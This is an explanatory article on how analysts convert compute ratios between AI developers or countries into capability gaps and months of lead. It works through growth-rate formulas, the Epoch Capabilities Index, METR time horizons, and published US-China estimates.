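# Converting compute ratios into AI capability gaps and months of lead

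## What is being converted, and into what

Developers build modern AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and one company or country may have three, ten or sixteen times as much computing power, or compute, as a rival. People who study competition in AI usually express this advantage as a gap in capability or time. A typical estimate is that a tenfold advantage in compute is equivalent to one to two years of progress.

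That claim links three quantities. The ten is a *compute ratio*, the leader's compute divided by the follower's at the same date and counted in the same way. The one to two years is a *time-equivalent lead*, an advantage expressed as months of progress. The third quantity, often unstated, is the *capability gap* that connects them, which is the difference between the two sides' models on some scale of ability. Two analysts who start from the same compute ratio can reach leads that differ by many months because they define one of the three quantities differently.

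### Compute, and how much of it a model needs

Compute is the amount of calculation used to make or run a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Analysts write these large totals as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, so the capacity of a stock of chips is a rate, while the compute used to make a model is a total.

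Developers use compute in several ways. *Training* adjusts a model's internal numbers, using a vast body of text and other data, until its predictions improve. *Reinforcement learning* is a form of training, usually a later stage, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, such as writing code that passed its tests. *Inference* means running a model to produce output. Reinforcement learning also requires a good deal of inference, because the model has to produce the attempts.

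The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time because researchers find better model designs, data and training recipes. This is called progress in *algorithmic efficiency*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated its rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They combined the capability scores of frontier models (the most capable of their day) with data on the compute behind them, and separated the progress due to more compute from the progress due to better software. They found that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability.

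*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips but methods twice as efficient has a fifth of the leader's effective compute.

The sixfold figure is enough to reproduce the claim that a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of one to two years. A follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute, knows all the same methods, and never gets more chips will match the leader's present model once methods are ten times as efficient. At a sixfold improvement per year, that takes log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. A 12-month lead would require a tenfold improvement per year, and a 24-month lead about 3.2-fold. The claim therefore depends on a belief about the speed of algorithmic progress and assumes that the follower's compute stays fixed. If its compute also grows, the lead is shorter.

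### What a ratio can count

The calculation above concerned the compute that goes into training one model. Most published ratios count something else.

A company's yearly compute covers its largest training run, research experiments, abandoned runs and inference for paying customers. A leader might have 100 units a year and a follower 10. If the leader has many customers and puts 10 units into training its best model, while the follower puts in 5, the leader has ten times the yearly compute but used only twice as much to train its best model. By the formula above, a ratio of two gives a lead of under five months.

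A country's total stock of chips is an even less direct measure of the compute behind any one model, because many companies share it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven. For single sites, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a ratio of about 14. The same formula converts these ratios to 13 and 18 months. Neither is a ratio of training runs, so neither result is a very reliable estimate of the lead between models.

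A compute ratio can also change with the unit used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates how much work chips can do when running AI agents, which depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. By that measure, Epoch AI found, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Some comparisons count dollars, and a ratio of dollars equals a ratio of FLOP only if both sides pay the same price for a unit of calculation. A compute ratio is therefore close to useless for conversion unless its source states what it counts.

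### Why a fixed ratio buys a fixed margin

Most conversions from a compute ratio to a capability gap assume *logarithmic returns*, meaning that each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds about the same amount of capability. In symbols, capability = a + b × log₁₀(compute), where b is the number of points that a tenfold increase adds. Subtracting the follower's capability from the leader's gives gap = b × log₁₀(ratio), which depends only on the ratio and not on the absolute amounts of compute.

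The table uses invented numbers, with b set at 10 points. The last column shows what the gap would be if capability rose in proportion to compute, at one point per 10^24 FLOP.

| Follower's compute | Leader's compute | Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap | Gap under proportional returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 110 | 120 | 10 | 9 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 120 | 130 | 10 | 90 |
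| 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 130 | 140 | 10 | 900 |

Under logarithmic returns, the tenfold advantage gives a 10-point gap however large both budgets become, whereas under proportional returns the gap would grow without limit as the budgets grew. The logarithm also makes differences between ratios matter less. With these numbers, a threefold advantage gives 4.8 points, a tenfold one 10 and a sixteenfold one only 12.

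The 15-month calculation required only that equal effective compute gives equal capability, whatever the shape of the curve relating them. The assumption of logarithmic returns is needed to estimate the size of the capability gap, which also requires a scale for measuring capability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The best models then all score near 100%, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so analysts can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 scored models.

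The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare pupils who took different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises with capability around that point. In Epoch's example, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. A computer program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best account for all the observed scores, without using information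 about compute or release dates.

The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch scaled them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) scores 150. The scale has no meaningful zero, so a model that scores 165 is not "10% better" than GPT-5.

In November 2026 Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian method, which gives each model a best estimate and a range of plausible values. The method allows direct statements of probability, such as Bogaart and colleagues' estimate of a 72% chance that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

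The top of the scale is the least reliable part, and questions about leads arise there. No finite capability yields an expected score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI trims perfect scores to 99.9% before fitting. The choice of cutoff matters because, on the ARC-AGI slope, the formula places a model that scores 99.9% about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, but a model that scores 99% only 22 points above it. Tim H (2026) raised this objection in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, within two weeks of the change. A model's other scores should dampen the effect, but they do so less as more benchmarks saturate. Using a simplified version of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* finds that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark locates a model to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% leaves an uncertainty of 4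 points.

Analysts convert a gap in ECI points into months by dividing it by the rate at which the frontier rises. Epoch AI puts that rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record at 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which is a lead of a little over four months at that rate.

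Sources disagree about whether one five-point step is as large as another. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear in its guide to the index, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but it adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, rejects even this limited claim. He argues that the spacing between models comes from the S-shaped curve Epoch chose to link capability to scores, and that other curves could fit the data as well but space the models differently. He compares the index to IQ, where nobody can check whether the step from 85 to 100 is the same amount of "smarter" as the step from 130 to 145.

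Lewis's more damaging criticism is that newer benchmarks exaggerate differences between models relative to older ones. Test designers target what current models can nearly do, and he estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from the change in benchmarks. He concedes that the choice of curve alone would leave the broad picture much the same, and he does not doubt that higher-scoring models are generally better. But a five-point gap in 2023 may have little in common with a five-point gap in 2026, so the ECI is safest for converting small, recent gaps, where the same benchmarks measure both the gap and the yearly rise.

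A high ECI rank also doesn't guarantee competence at a job. Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two ranked highest.

### METR's time horizon

The other common scale has units that a layperson can grasp. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, that it completes on half its attempts. Lewis explains that METR fits the horizon with practically the same S-shaped formula as the ECI, using the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability.

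The horizon is a length of time, so it has a true zero and "twice as long" is meaningful, but treating it as an amount of capability leads to strange results. Lewis cites horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step, this strange result disappears, and so does the dramatic upward curve. Lewis suspects that the exponential comes from people rather than AI, because the time humans need rises very steeply as a task gets harder for them. The horizon also depends on whose time is measured. METR's own engineers did certain tasks from its codebase about ten times faster than the people it had used as a baseline.

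The two scales agree fairly well. At the ECI's launch, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling every 4.3 months, near the four months that analysts commonly quote. But METR's results are among the benchmarks that feed the ECI, and Lewis thinks both scales have the same distortion around 2024, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

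### Looking back and looking forward

Even when the capability gap is known, the question "how many months behind?" has two answers. For example, the leader might be at 160 on ECI today and gaining 14 points a year, while the follower is at 153 and gaining 10. The capability gap is 7 points, which is the vertical distance between their lines on a chart of ECI over time.

The *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has today. It is the length of a level line drawn left from the follower's position to the leader's line, which here is 7/14 of a year, or 6 months. The *forward-looking lag* is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. It is the length of a level line drawn right from the leader's position to the follower's line, which here is 7/10 of a year, or 8.4 months. If both sides climbed at 14 points a year,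 the two lags would be equal. The 15 months calculated earlier for a tenfold ratio is a forward-looking lag.

The two measures can differ more in real cases. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) puts Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the backward measure. Based on the paper's trend lines, however, Chinese models would need about 11 months to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

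The backward-looking lag is more robust than the forward-looking lag because it concerns past events and, in its simplest form, requires only a ranking of models. An analyst finds the last leading model that scored below the follower and the first that scored above it, then notes their release dates. If Lewis is right that the spacing of the ECI is a convention, the analyst would still pick the same two models, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change their order. The forward-looking lag involves extending a trend line, so it depends on the spacing and on a guess about the follower's future compute and methods.

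Both lags depend on which date is used for each model. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. That six-week difference is a small error in a lead of two years but a large one in a lead of five months.

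## Dividing a compute ratio by the frontier's growth rate

A follower that never gets more chips has to wait for better methods, and if methods improve sixfold a year, it needs 15 months to make up a tenfold compute ratio. Because real followers keep buying chips, the conversion analysts most often use assumes that both sides' compute grows at the same pace, and measures the lead by how long ago the leader had the compute that the follower has now.

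Suppose the leader has R times the follower's training compute today, and that the leader's training compute multiplies by g each year. Its compute t years ago was today's figure divided by g^t, which equals the follower's present compute when g^t = R. Solving for t and converting years to months gives

months of lead = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A tenfold ratio and fivefold yearly growth give 12 × 2.303 / 1.609, or about 17 months. If the follower's compute also grows fivefold a year, the forward-looking lag is 17 months too.

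Like the 15-month calculation, the formula doesn't require a scale of capability, but its results depend on g. An error in g changes every lead by the same percentage, whatever the compute ratio.

### How fast frontier training compute grows

Most analysts take g from Epoch AI's estimates of the compute behind published models. Epoch AI had 333 such estimates for its analysis of models released up to May 2024, up from 98 in its 2022 study. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date, then repeated the fit on random resamples of the data to see how much the slope varied. The last column below shows the formula applied to its results.

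| Models | Period | Growth per year | Epoch AI's interval | Lead from a tenfold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× | 20 months |
| Ten largest at the time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× | 17 months |
| Ten largest at the time of release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× | 19 months |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× | 17 months |

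Epoch AI summarized these as growth of four to five times a year. The choice between groups changes the estimated length of a tenfold compute lead by only about three months. The last row is the most relevant to current competition but also the least certain, with an interval of 14 to 24 months.

Growth in the training compute of the largest models slowed around 2018. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that early experiments were small compared with the chips already available, so developers could scale up quickly until runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed dedicated clusters. The growth rate of 4.2 times a year excludes two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers recent growth to 3.3 times a year, at which a tenfold compute ratio converts to 23 months.

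As a check, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and released in May 2020. Fourfold growth a year predicts a largest model of 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out at an estimated 2 × 10^25, and 4 × 10^25 by December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra came out at an estimated 5 × 10^25. The predictions are close to these estimates, but the growth rate came partly from the same models. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have had to choose a rate between threefold and sevenfold a year.

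Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* currently estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, at which a tenfold compute lead equals 20 to 15 months of growth. Much of the evidence is old, though. In a footnote to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI notes that data on closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025, so the fivefold rate is a good measurement of growth up to then but closer to an extrapolation afterwards.

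Training compute is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run, and Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor has grown since 2018. The number of chips rose 1.69 times a year (10th to 90th percentile 1.5 to 1.91), run length 1.53 times (1.37 to 1.71) and chip speed 1.41 times (1.36 to 1.48). The product of these rates is about 3.6, less than the 4.17 that Epoch AI measured for training compute directly, because Epoch AI lacks data on at least one factor for many models. For models with data on all three, the product is 4.27. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest.

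The share due to run length matters for the conversion because a follower can choose how long to train. With a third of the leader's chips, it can match the compute of a three-month run by training for nine months, but this takes six months longer. Few followers can extend their runs much beyond that. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because waiting for better chips and methods would bring larger gains, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027.

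### Which growth rate belongs in the divisor

Better methods also improve models. In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, with a range of two to six. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Analysts disagree about whether to divide by five or by fifteen, and the right choice depends on when the follower gets the leader's methods.

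If compute grows by a factor of g = 5 per year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of s = 3, and the leader's effective compute today is 1, then t years ago it was 1/15^t. Training runs were smaller by a factor of 5^t, and algorithms were less efficient by a factor of 3^t.

If the follower already has the leader's current methods, its effective compute is 1/R of the leader's. The leader was at that level t years ago, where 15^t = R. For a tenfold ratio, that was about 10 months ago. The leader's run was then about 3.9 times smaller than today's and its methods about 2.5 times less efficient, which together give the factor of ten. The follower's run today is about 2.5 times smaller than the leader's was then, but its methods are more efficient by the same factor.

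If methods reach the follower with the same delay as capability, the follower uses the methods of t years ago, and its effective compute is 1/(R × 3^t) of the leader's. Setting this equal to 1/15^t cancels the 3^t and leaves 5^t = R, so the lead does not depend on how fast algorithms improve. The follower now has the same compute and methods that the leader had 17 months ago.

| Compute ratio | Methods arrive as late as capability (divide by 5× growth) | Follower has current methods (divide by 15× growth) |
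|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 months | 2 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 10 months |
| 16 | 21 months | 12 months |

So a sixteenfold ratio can mean a lead of 12 months or 21 months even when everyone agrees about the chips. The right-hand column also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. A tenfold ratio gives 12 months if that rate is twofold a year and 8 months if it is sixfold.

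The two columns are special cases of one formula. If the leader's methods reach the follower after d years, then

lead in years = (ln R + d × ln s) / ln(g × s).

With the same growth rates, each month that methods take to spread between companies adds about 0.4 months to the lead. A tenfold compute ratio gives a lead of 10 months with no delay, a little under 13 with a six-month delay, and 15 with a one-year delay. If ideas take half a year to spread, the lead should therefore be much closer to the right-hand column than to the left.

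Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model the shared-methods case formally in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, performance is a function of the compute budget, and the function improves over time for everybody. A given level of performance therefore gets cheaper (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Their example of the access effect is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Since every developer has the same function at any one date, cheaper training lets followers reach old capabilities while the biggest spender keeps reaching new ones first. The model contains no growth rates, so it gives the order in which developers reach a capability but not the number of months between them. Pilz and colleagues also expect large developers to keep some methods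 to themselves in practice, which moves the answer back towards the left-hand column.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter export controls, gives a reason to expect the side with less compute to catch up slowly. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that show which ideas work, so the side with more chips also discovers more. The paper cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector under stronger controls. It also suggests that tighter controls, combined with action against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. An elevenfold ratio converts to 18 months if the frontier grows fivefold a year and to 11 months if it grows fifteenfold. Anthropic doesn't derive its range from the ratio, so it may be a coincidence that 18 months falls within it.

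The formula also assumes that the follower's methods improve at the same rate whatever the leader does, which is a problem if the follower gets most of its progress from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing about 11% of the remaining capability gap each month. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks, so the follower absorbs less each month. In Gan's baseline, the follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. Gan fitted the model to the six- and 12-month figures, which are judgements by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so the model is not evidence that those figures are right. It does show how a backward-looking lag of six months can go with a forward-looking lag twice as long.

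### Tenfold as one to two years

Scott Alexander's late 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, contains a well-known statement of the rule that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years of lead. Alexander counts total FLOP on each side, puts the American advantage at tenfold, and equates that with half a generation to one generation of models, where a generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

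He does not show a derivation, but the formula gives a lead within his range for any g between 3.2 and 10, and fivefold growth puts it near the middle. But he also thinks that most advances in one country quickly reach the other, by diffusion or theft. That implies using the fifteenfold divisor, which gives a lead of 10 months, slightly below his range. OpenAI historically used about 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered GPT than for the one before, so a tenfold advantage is half a generation on a logarithmic scale. That supports the low end of his range of half a generation to one generation.

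Alexander uses the ratio to judge how much safety rules would shorten America's lead. He estimates that testing a model for dangerous capabilities, as the laws then under discussion would require, might cost $25 million against a training bill of $25 to $75 billion, or about a thousandth. People at AI companies told him that the total, including staff and delay, would be nearer 1%. He allows another 1% for later rules, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. Together these would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold, which by the formula shortens the lead by less than five days at fivefold growth and less than three at fifteenfold. Rules that added 10% to costs would shorten it by about three weeks at fivefold growth.

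Because the lead in months depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, a small increase in safety spending barely shortens it. Delay shortens it directly. A rule that holds back every American model for 30 days reduces the lead by 30 days, whatever the compute ratio. Alexander includes delay in his 1%, and critics of safety rules should challenge that step, since a modest review period would outweigh all the spending he counts.

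He compares this with chip exports. Using projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the chips each country would add in 2026, he estimates the American advantage at about 30-fold without smuggling, tenfold with smuggling at its usual rate, and 1.7-fold if America sold advanced chips to China freely. At fivefold annual growth, these ratios convert to leads of 25, 17 and 4 months. They are ratios of new chips, not of all the chips each side owns, so the lead would only approach those figures as new chips came to make up most of each side's stock. Even so, no reasonable choice of divisor would close the gap between five days and 21 months.

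### Three to six months from a ratio of less than two

The AI Futures Project started from a similar national advantage but reached a much smaller lead. It estimated that, as of 2024, America had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a ratio of five. At fivefold growth a year, that ratio would convert to a 12-month lead, but the project's scenario of AI development has China three to six months behind America through 2028.

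The lead shrinks because the forecast compares projects rather than countries. The AI Futures Project put Google at about 15% of world compute and OpenAI at 5–10%. It supposes that China, starting in 2026, pools two thirds of its chips in one national effort with 10% of world compute, while the leading American project has 15–20%. The ratio is then 1.5 to 2, and with fivefold growth the formula gives 3 to 5 months, close to the forecast. The AI Futures Project does not say that it used this formula. If algorithmic secrets leak easily between companies, as it argues, fifteenfold growth seems the better rate, and the formula then gives 2 to 3 months.

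Later estimates are close to the forecast share for the leading American project but suggest that the Chinese share is too high. Epoch AI put OpenAI at 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI's capacity growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Another year at those rates would take OpenAI to 13–20%. Bogaart and colleagues found that only about 10% of AI compute since 2022 had gone to China, so a Chinese project with 10% of the world's total would need every AI chip in the country. If China pooled two thirds of that 10%, the ratio would be between 2.3 and 3, and the lead 6 to 8 months.

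The AI Futures Project calls its assumptions conservative because it also assumes that America enforces chip controls poorly and barely centralises. But the answer falls from 12 months to about 4 because of a single assumption, that China concentrates its chips and America does not.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula gives the right answer if four things hold: growth is steady and equal on both sides, each developer's compute goes into one training run, the two sides are equally skilled, and the models trained with the most compute are the best. Steady growth is already in some doubt, since the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the rate at which training compute has grown.

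The assumption that a company's compute all goes into one training run is far from true. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' total spending on R&D compute with their spending on the final runs behind released models. The final runs took 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

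If final runs took the same share of research compute at every company, even a low share would cancel in the ratio, but the share differs between OpenAI and MiniMax. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and MiniMax spent $141 million over a roughly comparable year, a ratio of 35. The ratio for final runs alone is about 15. At fivefold annual growth, the first ratio converts to a lead of 27 months and the second to 20 months.

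One would expect a follower to have a higher share, because it can learn from the leader what works and skip some experiments. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess. Without that model, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, and most of the seven-month difference disappears. The shares are also ratios of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

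The largest run's share of the field's training compute also varies from year to year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) found that the largest model of a year usually accounted for between 10% and 50% of the training compute of all the notable models in Epoch AI's database for that year. The share was 46% in 2020, with GPT-3, and 15% in 2022, with Google's Minerva. The ends of that range differ by a factor of five, or a year of growth, so the field's total compute gives only a rough estimate of the size of the next record run.

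Compute that does not go into training is still useful. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) treats America's tenfold compute advantage as ten times more AI workers, and criticises the focus on preventing China from matching American models. On that view, the advantage is mostly that America can run more copies of a model, which a lead measured in months of model progress does not capture.

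The equal-skill assumption is hard to test from outside. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61 times in the compute they need to reach a given capability, while shared improvements raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it covers. The paper also concludes that private methods matter less for a lead at the frontier than for reproducing known capabilities in smaller, cheaper models. Even a twofold difference in efficiency changes the lead by three months at fifteenfold growth. The lead grows if the follower needs twice the leader's compute for the same result, because a tenfold ratio then works like a twentyfold one, and it shrinks if the follower needs half as much.

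The AI Futures Project argues that China would gain little from having two to four times as much research talent as America. In its model, even a thousandfold increase in top-quality researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, because compute for experiments runs short. But if the speed-up follows the same power law at small scales, two to four times the researchers would make progress about 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, which is too large a difference to dismiss in a race over a few months.

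GPT-5 is the clearest counterexample to defining the frontier by compute. OpenAI released it as its new best model, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) judges that it very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times more on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, than on post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. Then they found ways to make much larger amounts of post-training effective. Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pre-training needed for a given performance by roughly ten times, so that with $2 million of post-training in each case, $20 million of pre-training could match $200 million. OpenAI was under pressure from rivals, and applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments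 than it could spare.

A tenfold saving equals about two years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate of threefold a year, and it reached the market within months. A follower that learned the technique early could have overtaken a leader that had several times as much compute.

The same article shows that the problem goes beyond one model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute of the largest models grew fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals. Less than threefold growth over two and a half years is at most about 1.55-fold a year. Using that rate alone in the formula turns a tenfold compute ratio into a lead of more than five years, which is absurd. Multiplying the rate by threefold annual algorithmic progress gives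 a more sensible 18 months, but algorithmic progress then accounts for most of the divisor.

Epoch AI expected compute to matter more again, because developers could not keep multiplying post-training compute for much more than a year before it took up most of the budget. It also noted that OpenAI's total spending on research compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even as the final training run shrank. A developer's total compute stock may therefore be a better guide to its progress than its largest run. OpenAI's stock grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025, and at that rate a tenfold compute ratio converts to a 20-month lead. This assumes that the follower lags the leader by the same amount of time in methods as in capabilities.

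## What happens when growth is unequal or slows

The formula for months of lead divides by a growth rate, assuming that compute grows at the same steady rate on both sides. When either condition fails, the same compute ratio converts to different numbers of months in different years. The number of months can double while the capability gap between the two sides' models stays the same.

### A tenfold ratio after a slowdown

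Suppose a leader has ten times its follower's compute, and both amounts have been growing fivefold a year. Growth then drops to twofold a year for both, so the ratio stays at ten. For simplicity, the example assumes that methods don't improve, so only compute changes capability, and that a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points on the invented scale used earlier. In the table, the leader's compute on the day of the slowdown is set to 1.

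| Time since the slowdown | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Capability gap | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1 | 10 points | 17 months |
| 1 year | 2 | 0.2 | 10 points | 24 months |
| 2 years | 4 | 0.4 | 10 points | 31 months |
| 3.3 years and after | 10 and rising | 1 and rising | 10 points | 40 months |

After one year, the follower has 0.2 units. The leader had 0.2 units a year before the slowdown, a fifth of what it had when the slowdown began, so the lag is two years. The lag keeps growing by a little over half a month each month until the follower reaches 1 unit. After that, the follower is reaching compute levels that the leader also reached during the slow period, so the lag stays at ln 10 / ln 2 years, or about 40 months.

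The forward-looking lag rises to 40 months on the day of the slowdown, because the follower then has to grow tenfold at a rate of twofold a year. An analyst who looked only at release dates would report a 17-month lead that day.

When growth slows, each month of lead represents less capability. At fivefold annual growth, the frontier on this scale rises 0.58 points a month, and at twofold growth only 0.25, so a 10-point gap equals 17 months at the first rate and 40 at the second. The slowdown doesn't change how much better the leader's models are at a given task, but it adds 23 months to the time the leader could stand still before the follower drew level. News that a lead has grown from 17 months to 24 therefore doesn't show that the capability gap has widened, unless the growth rate is also known.

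Better methods shorten these lags. If methods improve threefold a year and both sides share them, the slowdown cuts the growth of effective compute from fifteenfold to sixfold a year, and the lag rises from 10 months to 15. This assumes methods would keep improving at the old rate with fewer new chips, which is doubtful.

### When one side grows faster

If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's threefold, again starting from a ratio of ten, the ratio grows by a third every year.

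| | Today | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 10 | 17.8 |
| Capability gap on the invented scale | 10 points | 12.5 points |
| Backward-looking lag | 20 months | 25 months |
| Forward-looking lag | 25 months | 31 months |

The two lags differ by five or six months only because the leader is growing faster than the follower. The lead also lengthens in the slowdown, but here it lengthens because the leader's capability advantage is growing.

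A follower that grows faster than the leader shrinks the ratio instead, and this seems to be happening at the top of the American industry. Epoch AI judges that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025, but in November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. It reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, while Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 came to nearly $40 billion on an annual basis. The ratio is therefore about 1.25, although a full-year commitment and an annualised quarter are not quite the same thing. At the estimated growth rates, the two companies would be level in about nine months. OpenAI's lead in compute now converts to about two months by either lag, which is less than the usual uncertainty about when a company first had a model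 working internally.

### Signs that growth may slow

The case for a slowdown rests mainly on construction. Epoch AI estimated how long a developer must wait between planning an investment in compute and using it, at different sizes of investment:

| What the developer needs | Size of investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
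| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center with its power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The wait for returns grows by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in scale. This slows growth because nobody knows what the next model will earn, so investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They pay for one step and see the returns before deciding on the next, and a longer wait delays each decision.

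In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI has a little over $15 billion worth of compute, and that value grows 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it reaches $1 trillion around 2030, but longer waits would delay this until about 2035. Reaching $1 trillion in ten years means growth of only about 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar also buys about 1.35 times as much calculation each year, so compute itself would grow about twofold a year, the slow rate in the worked example.

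This forecast is quite imprecise. The article gives the extra wait for each tenfold increase as a year in one place and eight months in another, and says four months is plausible. Some builders also work faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. The limit applies to a developer's total compute, so training runs can grow faster for a while by taking a larger share of it. For this reason, Epoch AI expected that they could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two. It based this on spending figures for mid-2025, so that period is nearly over.

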